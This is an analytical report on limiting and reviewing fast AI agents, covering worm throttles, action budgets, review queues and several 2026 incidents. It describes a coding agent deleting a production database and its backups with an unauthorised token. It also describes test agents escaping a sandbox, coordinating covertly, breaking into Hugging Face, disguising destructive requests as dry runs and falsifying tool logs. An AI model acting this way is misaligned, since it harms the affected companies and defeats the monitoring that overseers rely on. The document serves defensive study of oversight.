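Rate limiters usually count actions per user, account or access key. Under a limit of 100 actions per minute, fifty agents with separate identities can therefore take 5,000 per minute together, and the textbook bound becomes 50b + 50rt. The limit can also be multiplied by accident. *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide for developers, warns that if several servers enforce a limit and each keeps its own count, the real limit is the stated one times the number of servers.

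The remedy is to count all the actions started by one customer or one task against a shared limit. But a single runaway agent can then use up the allowance of the other 49, so a company probably needs a cap for each agent as well as one for the group.

A shared counter must also handle requests that arrive almost together. The limiter reads the count, compares it with the limit and writes the new count. If a second request arrives between the read and the write, both may take the last token. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes how its engineers ran into this problem. They rejected a leaky bucket, the mirror image of a token bucket, partly because their storage system couldn't carry out its steps as one indivisible operation. They also found the leaky bucket's two settings hard to tune, and chose a sliding window instead.

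### Delaying instead of refusing

The best evidence on limiting fast, hostile software comes from research on worms. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed slowing an infected computer's connections to new machines. An infected computer connects to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently.

Twycross and Williamson built the device at Hewlett-Packard and described it in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). The throttle keeps a list of the five addresses a computer has contacted most recently and lets connections to them through immediately. Once the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue, and the throttle releases one address from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

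The rate limit delays new connections rather than refusing them so that a mistake does little harm. A legitimate user who opens an unusual number of connections waits a second or two, whereas a refusal would break whatever the user was doing.

The cut-off at 100 also means that the faster a worm tries new addresses, the fewer connections it makes before it is stopped. If a program tries v new addresses a second, the queue grows by v − 1 a second and fills after 100/(v − 1) seconds. One connection a second gets out during that time, so the total is about 100/(v − 1). For 20 attempts a second that gives about five, and Twycross and Williamson measured five, over 5.4 seconds. The real worm Nimda got one connection out before the throttle stopped it after a quarter of a second. Slammer, which sent 850 packets a second in their test, was stopped after 0.02 seconds and got none out.

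The same formula shows that the throttle fails against slow programs. A program that tries 1.2 new addresses a second makes about 500 connections over more than eight minutes before the queue fills. At one address a second or slower, the queue never fills and the program can continue indefinitely.

The throttle protects other computers from the infected one, so its value depends on how many computers have it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a test network of 16 vulnerable machines and repeated each experiment ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't reached them all after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread. The network was tiny, but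 the pattern matches the finding about partial content filters in the section on intrusion detection, which was that fast code spreads along whatever paths remain open. An agent with a strict limit on one tool but none on its command line still has an open path.

### What the throttle did to normal traffic

Twycross and Williamson received no complaints from the researchers who tried the throttle, and it flagged none of the legitimate traffic they replayed through a simulator as a virus. Schechter and colleagues found more disruption when they ran a copy of the throttle on traffic records from an internet provider. It needlessly slowed 84 of 404 computers in the first record and 59 of 451 in the second. The true numbers could be higher, because they counted a computer as slowed only if its queue grew beyond five, and their records left out traffic that stayed inside the local network.

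One cause is that a single web page may load images from ten or more servers. Mail servers and web crawlers also normally contact more than one new machine a second, so the throttle would eventually cut them off. An AI agent doing research on the web behaves much like a crawler. If it opened two new sites a second, the throttle would block it after 100 seconds.

The throttle worked well against fast code in these records. It stopped two computers infected with the CodeRed II worm after six and seven connections, but two slower scanners made 102 and 526 connections before it stopped them. The formula gives 526 connections for a scanner making about 1.2 attempts a second.

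Schechter and colleagues proposed using credits to limit how often a computer contacts new addresses. Each computer starts with ten credits, loses one when it contacts a new address, and gets two back if the connection succeeds. A balance above ten shrinks by up to a third every second, so no computer can accumulate enough for a large burst. A computer that has had no credits for four seconds gets one. Scanners soon run out of credits because most of their connections fail, while normal users earn as many as they need. The credit limit did not needlessly slow any computer in either record. Together with a sequential test, it stopped all four of those scanners after ten connections, regardless of their speed.

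Raising an agent's action limit after each success would be risky, though, because harmful actions often succeed. An agent that deletes the wrong files gets a success message each time, so its limit would rise and it could delete more. Schechter and colleagues point out that even a worm could evade this kind of limit by alternating its guesses with connections to addresses known to respond.

A better signal of abuse can improve accuracy more than a better limit. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several schemes on real traffic and found substantially fewer errors in those based on DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into addresses. A worm that guesses addresses skips the name lookup that people's programs normally make before connecting.

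### Several windows at once

An operator can also combine limits over different periods. *Rate Limiting Patterns* gives the example of 10 requests a second, 100 a minute and 1,000 an hour. The hourly limit reduces the daily maximum from 144,000 requests to 24,000. An agent acting every 1.5 seconds would reach only the hourly limit, after 25 minutes.

*A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment* (Sekar, Xie and colleagues, 2006) explains why a limit on contacts can allow a lower average rate over a long window than over a short one. In a week of traffic from 1,133 computers in a university department, users often contacted many machines in a short burst but seldom kept it up. The number of different machines contacted in 500 seconds was therefore much less than 25 times the number in 20 seconds. A detector with a single 20-second window, set to catch slow worms, raised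 3.37 alarms every ten seconds, or about 29,000 a day. A detector with several windows, up to 500 seconds long, could catch the same range of worms with about 350 alarms a day.

Sekar and colleagues then simulated a slow worm, making one attempt every two seconds, among 100,000 computers of which 5% were vulnerable. The network slowed suspicious computers at once, and administrators disconnected them one to eight minutes later. After 1,000 seconds, the worm had infected 10% of the vulnerable computers with limits over several time windows, about 30% with a single 20-second window, and about 60% when the network relied on disconnection alone. Both kinds of limit were set to disrupt 0.5% of normal activity, so the comparison between them is fair, though the results come from a simulation.

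The gain may be smaller for AI agents, because it depends on users who work in bursts and then rest, and an agent may work at the same pace all day. Its total actions then grow in a straight line, so a long window adds little. The number of *different* files or customers it touches may still level off, in which case that number would be better to count.

### Budgets that don't refill

An action budget has no refill, so it removes the r × t term from the bound. After N actions, the agent stops until somebody grants it more. The table compares how many operations different limits allow in thirty minutes.

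| Limit | Agent, one action every 1.5 seconds | Script, 1,000 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1.8 million |
| Fixed window, 100 a minute | 1,200 | 3,100 at most |
| Token bucket, 100 a minute, 10 tokens | 1,200 | 3,010 |
| Budget of 500 operations | 500 | 500 |

Developers use three main kinds of budget for AI agents. A turn limit caps how many times the model may decide on a next step. A spending cap limits the cost of running the model. An effect limit caps what the agent does to the outside world, such as how many records it changes or emails it sends.

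Caps on turns and spending work well against runaway loops, in which software repeats a step because it receives no signal to stop. Knight Capital's router was in such a loop in 2012. An AI agent can get into one by rerunning a failing test each time it reads the same error. A rate limit of 100 actions a minute would not stop an agent looping at 40 a minute, which could continue all night.

The cost of a loop can grow faster than its length, because the model normally processes the whole history of the task again at every turn. Suppose each turn takes 1.5 seconds and adds 500 tokens to the history, and the model charges a dollar per million tokens read. Before any discount for repeated text, a hundred turns would cost about $2.50 and a thousand about $250. A cap of 100 turns would end this loop after two and a half minutes, and a cap of $20 would end it after about seven.

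Caps on tokens, spending or turns don't measure damage. An instruction to delete a database may be 50 tokens long and cost a fraction of a cent. A script that changes 500,000 records counts as one turn. If an agent can start 300 sub-agents and each gets its own 100 turns, the sub-agents can take 30,000 turns in total.

The right turn cap depends heavily on the task. The bug-fixing runs that Modgil studied took 25 to 59 actions, so a cap of 60 would have let all of them finish. Moonshot's swarm of agents makes more than 4,000 tool calls on a single task. A single cap high enough for both would allow the bug-fixing agent about seventy times as many actions as it needs.

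### Counting the effects

A limit on effects can catch a fast script that a turn cap misses. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A model can't decide on nearly 480 files a second one by one, so a command or script presumably did the deleting. A budget of 1,000 deleted files would have stopped it after about two seconds and saved the other 47,000. A fixed-window limit of 100 deletions a minute would have allowed no more than 300 in that time.

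Either limit would have had to count files, but ordinary operating systems control which files a program may delete, not how many. An operator would need to put the counter between the agent and the disk, where a script can't bypass it.

Stopping halfway can also do harm. If a script is moving 500,000 customer records to a new format and the budget runs out after 1,000, the records are left in two formats. Many databases can avoid this with a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The database makes the changes provisionally, counts the affected records, and undoes everything if the count exceeds the budget, so the budget works as a blocking check on the whole script.

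### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single API call, which is a request from one program to another. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the request went to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

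According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live data and the recent backups. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised that the token allowed such deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that PocketOS was running the agent on its live systems rather than in a test environment.

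No limit on the rate or number of actions could have prevented this, except a limit of zero, which amounts to removing the permission. The harmful action was a single call, so even a limit of one a day would have allowed it. A faster alarm would not have helped either, because the exposure was complete after that one call.

This account comes from Crane, the founder, who had reason to stress the failings of Cursor and Railway. The Verge also advises caution because some details come from the chatbot's explanation of its actions, which may be wrong. The main fact for judging a rate limit, that a single call deleted a volume, doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

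The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered, and ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore it within an hour of joining the public discussion. ChatAI also wrote that a full reconstruction would take weeks, so it is unclear how complete that first restoration was. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists significant data loss but not the recovery. The lasting damage was probably much smaller than early reports suggested, but the company still had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

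Unlike a cap, a delay could have helped. If a provider hides a deleted volume at once but keeps the data for a week, the customer has that long to reverse the deletion. Like Williamson's queue, this inconveniences legitimate users very little.

### Weighting actions by their effect

A budget can account for severity if more severe actions use up more of it. Token buckets already allow this. Network engineers often deduct a token per byte instead of per packet, and *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA*, an explanation of the method for programmers, describes a bucket that fills in proportion to each action's weight. An action that needs more tokens than the bucket can hold cannot pass, however long the agent waits. The operator can refuse such actions outright or send them to a person for approval.

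One reasonable way to set the cost is by expected loss:

**weight = records affected × loss per record × chance that the change can't be undone**

Suppose an agent tries to delete 500,000 records worth $2 each. If the company has good backups and estimates a 1% chance of permanent loss, the deletion has a weight of $10,000. If the same call also deletes the backups, the chance is close to 100% and the weight is about $1 million. With a budget of $20,000, the agent could make the first deletion but not the second.

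PocketOS would probably have got this weight wrong. The company didn't know what the token allowed. If it had also assumed that the backups were safe, it would have put the chance of permanent loss near 1%, and the budget would have permitted the call. A provider such as Railway is better placed to set the weight because it knows what a volume contains, but it doesn't know what the data is worth to the customer.

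Reversibility is also hard to judge for actions that change nothing. Reading a customer file leaves it intact, so a weight based on changes would be zero. But if the agent then sends the contents to a stranger, nobody can take them back. The harm comes from the combination, and a budget that adds up separate weights would not reflect it unless the weight of sending a message depended on what the agent had read.

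People may not agree on the weights either. Turan's reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, even though they only had to answer yes or no. A company can check its weights by replaying logs of past work and counting the legitimate tasks that would have run out of budget, much as Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded traffic through their simulator. This can show that the weight for editing a record is too high. It is much less useful for setting the weight for deleting a production database, because logs of normal work contain hardly any examples.

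## Why did early alerts not stop OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was much larger than the single call at PocketOS, but it left people more time to respond. OpenAI's security monitoring had raised an alert about agents in the same test two weeks before the break-in.

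The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software security flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and later used it to reach the internet.

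Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Their remit covered the agents' actions, but not OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. The history of OpenAI's alerts and decisions therefore comes from the company itself, although it hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

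### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's first warning came from staff around 26 May, when agents in training first reached the internet through Artifactory. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. On the same day, agents in another workload used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says this incident had no connection to the July intrusion, though the two were fairly similar.

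At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for open services. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The alert was prompt and the diagnosis largely correct, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

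OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but one plausible reason is that a hacking test always produces activity that looks like hacking. A port sweep would be alarming from an agent doing the accounts, but in ExploitGym it could pass for part of the task. Staff had to judge whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or OpenAI's own network, and an alert about a port sweep isn't enough to tell.

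The agents continued for another week. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded Artifactory, causing an outage. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 5 July, and responders who were restoring the service opened a security incident at 19:50. This time they recognised that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

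The volume of activity helped the defenders in this case. Agents that sent fewer requests might not have caused an outage and could have kept their administrator rights for longer.

The repair fixed flaws in the software but left the agents just as inclined to look for a way out. OpenAI says that when testing resumed, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance. Yet the responders of 27 June had identified it eight days earlier, and another team at the company had seen it in May.

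### Two weeks between alerts

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after testing resumed, and had a new message board by that afternoon. Wijk and colleagues count more than 50 agents and over a thousand messages on the main board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a monitor that sampled agents at random would mostly have picked ones that never used the board.

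On 10 July an agent found 14 leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and first ran a command on one at 16:07. They went from controlling one part of the system to administering several clusters, or groups of servers, in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

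OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests linked to Artifactory. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for pausing activity that staff cannot clear. A stop within 30 minutes of the alert would have come before all of this.

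It would have come six days too late for Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

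### A weekend at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion from a correlation between several signals, with help from a language model that separates security signals from everyday noise. No single alarm had been enough, and SANS, which trains security staff, notes that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

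Several security tools produced signals during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. But the alerts kept too low a priority, and nobody correlated them in time. The agents moved through several internal clusters over the weekend of Saturday 11 July. Almost 58 hours passed between the first data leak and the last recovered action, which came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off access.

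Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents ran their first command at 16:07 on Saturday, took over a whole machine by 19:53, and had administrator access across several clusters by 22:43. A responder who cut them off within three hours of the first command would have prevented both. But the new rule applies only to signals already rated as severe, so Hugging Face also had to improve how it rates signals.

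The investigation was also delayed. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

### How fast were the agents?

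Hugging Face's own figures show that the attack averaged only one action every 22 seconds, although the company calls it "machine-speed". Investigators recovered 17,613 actions, which the company usually rounds to 17,600. The first was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The table uses noze's daily totals, which come from Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July.

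| Day | Recovered actions | Average seconds between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 |

An office worker who acts every 30 seconds isn't much slower than the agents were on average, and three such people working at once would have slightly outpaced the agents on their busiest day, but the agents didn't need sleep. Nearly three quarters of their actions came in the last three days, when they were inside Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face at first confused the length of the whole campaign with the time the agents spent in its systems, which was about two and a half days.

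These averages understate the agents' speed. A daily total doesn't show bursts, such as those from scripts, and it includes only what investigators could recover, largely from an outside sandbox that the agents used as a base. On the message board alone, agents posted about four times as many items as there are recovered actions, an average of one every six or seven seconds.

The bigger difficulty for Hugging Face was probably the number of dead ends. Skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that most actions led nowhere and that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. An analyst who spent one minute on each recovered action would need 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

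Failures can also reveal an attacker. Threshold Random Walk, the scan detector described earlier, can flag a source after only about four more failures than successes. But these agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so a detector that counted failures by source might have recorded only a few from each. The agents also did little that looked destructive. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that they made every destructive request to its cloud services as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A monitor that alerted only when data was deleted would therefore not have been triggered.

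The pace of the attack halved on 12 July, but apparently not because anyone intervened. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, ended together at around the start of that day, for reasons they don't know. This may be why the most active period of the attack ended.

### Where the time went

Staff sometimes knew what the agents were doing and still let them continue, so it helps to split the exposure formula's "time to decide" into the time staff took to understand what was happening and the time they took to choose a response.

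| Episode | Detecting | Understanding | Deciding | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26–27 June | At most 28 hours after the agents gained administrator rights | Largely correct | Staff let the run continue | No attempt |
| OpenAI, 4–7 July | Within a day of the outage, but nine days after the agents gained those rights | Staff found the compromise, but leaders missed the message board | Repair, then resume | Artifactory offline the same day |
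| OpenAI, 8–19 July | 11.5 days after the agents reached the internet | Under 6 hours, including the decision; the link to Hugging Face took until 20 July | Stop ExploitGym | Began at 17:37 on 19 July |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Signals during the attack, but no early escalation | Late, through correlation | Cut off access | By Monday afternoon |

Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took 282 hours to begin stopping the runs, and 98% of that time passed before it detected the problem. An instant response on 19 July would have shortened the delay by less than six hours. But if the alert of 27 June counts as detection, OpenAI detected the problem within about a day and took another three weeks to shut ExploitGym down.

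The June alert should count at least as a warning about how these agents behaved. Staff could not have learned from it that agents would attack Hugging Face, because that attack had not begun. But it had already led responders to the message board and to the agents' misuse of Artifactory, both of which were central in July.

Responders also needed days to find everything they wanted to stop, because there were so many copies and workloads. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. They found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

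All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends. The first was on Saturday 27 June, the second on Sunday 5 July, the day after Independence Day, and the third on Sunday 19 July, at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI does not name the timing as a cause, and its on-call staff may work elsewhere. But agents work through weekends, so an average response time measured mostly on weekdays could be misleading.

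### Too fast for the monitors, or misjudged by people?

The agents' speed clearly mattered. If they had worked at a tenth of their actual pace from 8 July, and OpenAI had still noticed them on 19 July, they would have got only as far as the real agents had by the early hours of 9 July. That was more than a day before one of the real agents found the Hugging Face credentials. The comparison is crude, since slower agents might have taken longer to set off the alert. But it shows that an eleven-day delay that might be harmless with a slow intruder can be very damaging with a fast one.

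Even so, the incident unfolded slowly enough for people to intervene. About 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak from Hugging Face, which was enough time for a person to read an alert, ask a colleague and stop a test. By comparison, Slammer infected most of its targets in ten minutes, and Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. The agents outpaced human oversight because one company did not notice them for eleven days and another did not escalate its alerts over a weekend.

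The evidence that people misjudged a timely alert is strongest for 27 June. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alerts during Hugging Face's weekend could have done so too, but they stayed at too low a priority, so it is less clear that anyone judged them at all.

Stopping the June run might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI interrupted the evaluations in early July, but agents were back on the internet about a day after the evaluations resumed. To prevent the July attack, staff would have had to conclude that the agents would keep looking for a way out, and leave the evaluation off until they had properly isolated the agents. The June advice may also have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed.

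The simplest explanation for why OpenAI did not stop the agents from 8 to 19 July is a gap in monitoring coverage. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than research tests such as ExploitGym. Misjudgement doesn't explain the failure, because staff had no alert to judge, and neither does speed, because the agents were active on the message board for days.

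In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that the main failure came even earlier, when OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but then connected them all to a shared service with network access. Horatau therefore calls the incident an operational failure rather than a sign of new AI abilities. Hugging Face partly agrees. It says a capable human attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses, but that the agents tested far more paths and replaced failed ones faster. A known design flaw can therefore become more dangerous as agents get faster, which is compatible with both companies' accounts.

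OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, an after-the-fact monitor could have been quick enough. The claim is plausible because Wijk and colleagues found that agents openly discussed their actions in their reasoning. But OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made the claim, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised that week.

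The monitor would also have depended on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool activity in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all the cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The agents' reasoning is probably more reliable evidence, because the agents showed no interest in altering it.

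Even with reliable records, an earlier page would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the test. On 27 June, on-call staff had advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

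## Can human review still protect against fast agents?

How much OpenAI's new 30-minute deadline helps depends on whether agents keep running while people decide. If an action needs approval, the agent waits, and a slow decision only delays its work. But agents usually keep running after they trigger an alert, so a slow decision leaves more time in which they could do harm.

Requiring approval also limits the backlog when reviewers are overloaded. An agent that stops for approval can't make another request while it waits, so fifty such agents never have more than fifty requests in the queue. Agents monitored after the fact keep producing alerts while earlier ones wait, so their queue can grow without limit.

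### Why queues form before reviewers run out of time

Long delays begin well before alerts outnumber what reviewers can handle. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes items in order. Items arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. If λ items arrive per hour on average and the reviewer can clear μ per hour, the average time from arrival to decision, waiting included, is

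**W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

as long as λ is below μ. The table applies this to a reviewer who can clear 30 items an hour, or one every two minutes.

| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Items that take over 30 minutes | Actions by one agent in the average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | Under 0.1% | 160 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 5% | 400 |
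| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 22% | 800 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 61% | 2,400 |

Raising the reviewer's load from 27 items an hour to 29 triples the average delay, because items sometimes arrive close together and a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. The reviewer also can't get ahead during quiet periods, because the next alerts don't exist yet. To decide 95% of items within half an hour, a company would have to leave this reviewer idle for a fifth of the day, which may look wasteful.

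Small changes in review time also have large effects on delay. When 29 items arrive an hour, spending 15 seconds less on each one cuts the average delay from 60 minutes to about 11. When 27 arrive an hour, a reviewer who spends 15 seconds more on each falls behind permanently. A manager who watches only the length of the queue will therefore reward hasty reviewing.

Having reviewers share a queue is a safer way to shorten delays. If two such reviewers share one queue with 54 arrivals an hour, the average delay is about 10.5 minutes, compared with 20 minutes if the arrivals are split between two separate queues.

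The model probably understates delays in an emergency, because it assumes that items arrive independently. One faulty agent might raise 60 alerts at once. If 27 other alerts still arrive every hour, the reviewer reduces the backlog by only three an hour and needs 20 hours to clear it. Grouping alerts by agent would help a lot, since all 60 may need only one decision.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

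OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new rules in August. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't determine conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

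Under the rule, doubt is a reason to stop a run, which is a real improvement on what happened in June, when staff advised that the run could continue. But someone still has to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time, whereas OpenAI's own wording is that the teams are "expected to pause the activity". That expectation would not by itself stop a run if nobody answered the page.

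In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a stricter arrangement for models in its research environment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and automatically stops the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary. After this kind of breach, the agent no longer keeps running if nobody answers the page.

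OpenAI also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and that output also halts if the system goes down. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. The delay arises because those servers reuse each permission check for a short time instead of constantly repeating it, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero.

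The next table converts these delays into actions, using the same illustrative speeds as before. OpenAI's own agents may well act more slowly.

| Delay | One agent, one action every 1.5 seconds | 300 such agents | A script, 1,000 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds to stop a job | 23 | 7,000 | 35,000 |
| 30 minutes to issue an alert | 1,200 | 360,000 | 1.8 million |
| Alert, decision and stop, each at its limit | 2,400 | 727,000 | 3.6 million |

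The 35 seconds are only 1% of the full delay, so eliminating them would hardly change exposure as long as a person makes the decision. If software stops the job automatically, they may be a large part of the remaining delay. Halting a model's output doesn't by itself end a script the model has already started, so the figures in the last column could be higher.

On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved search used a weakness in the DNS setup to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after 2.5 hours. Nearly nine tenths of that delay came after the person had started looking. An agent that acts every 1.5 seconds would take 6,000 actions in 2.5 hours. If the alert had the highest priority, staff took far longer than the August rule allows.

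OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The Next Web notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing is monitored. If half were, monitoring would add about 10% to total computing costs. That is a considerable expense for a company short of computing capacity. Most of the spending goes toward finding problems, but on 20 September the slow part was deciding what to do about one.

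### Fifty transcripts a week at Anthropic

Pistillo and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's own publications, that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and that people read around 50 of them. Software filters and summarises the flags before staff choose which to read. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people read roughly one transcript in a million, or fewer.

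Reading every flag might be possible, but it would take a lot of staff. At two minutes per flag, 100,000 flags a week would take about 3,300 hours, the work of 83 full-time reviewers. But a transcript may contain hundreds of actions. If each flag took an hour to review, the company would need 2,500 reviewers, even with no allowance for queues.

Fifty reviews a week can do very little to stop a fast agent while it is acting. They are probably most useful for checking whether the monitors and filters work, though 50 is a small number even for that. Staff choose the cases to review from what the filter passes on, so the reviews provide little evidence about what it discards.

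Suppose staff instead read 50 discarded flags at random and found nothing serious. By a standard statistical rule, they could then be 95% confident that the true share of serious cases is no more than about 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 6%, so the filter could still be discarding about 6,000 serious cases a week. If staff read 3,000 flags and found nothing serious, the limit would be 0.1%, or 100 cases a week. They could do this sampling slowly, over months, if the filter stayed the same.

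OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents produced far fewer alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, from tens of millions of records of agents' work, and none of the highest severity. One person could easily review that many, about seven a day. The count alone doesn't show whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed a lot.

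### Approval fatigue

Approving actions one by one avoids the exposure, but people may stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another until they no longer look closely at them. These users are usually supposed to supervise the agent but also want it to finish their task, and each refusal delays their own work.

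The evidence for this is suggestive but mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts, one of which calls the work "stultifying". They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from deciding whether to allow a deletion.

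None of these findings shows how often tired people approve harmful actions. Knight Capital's unread emails show that staff can ignore warnings, though nobody had asked them to approve anything.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue either, because most requests are harmless. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a relevant example of 1,000 items: 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. Someone who approved everything unread would be right at least 95% of the time. Checking a random 100 of their decisions would hardly help, because only about two would involve defects, and missing one would halve the measured detection rate. Two reviewers who approved everything would also agree perfectly.

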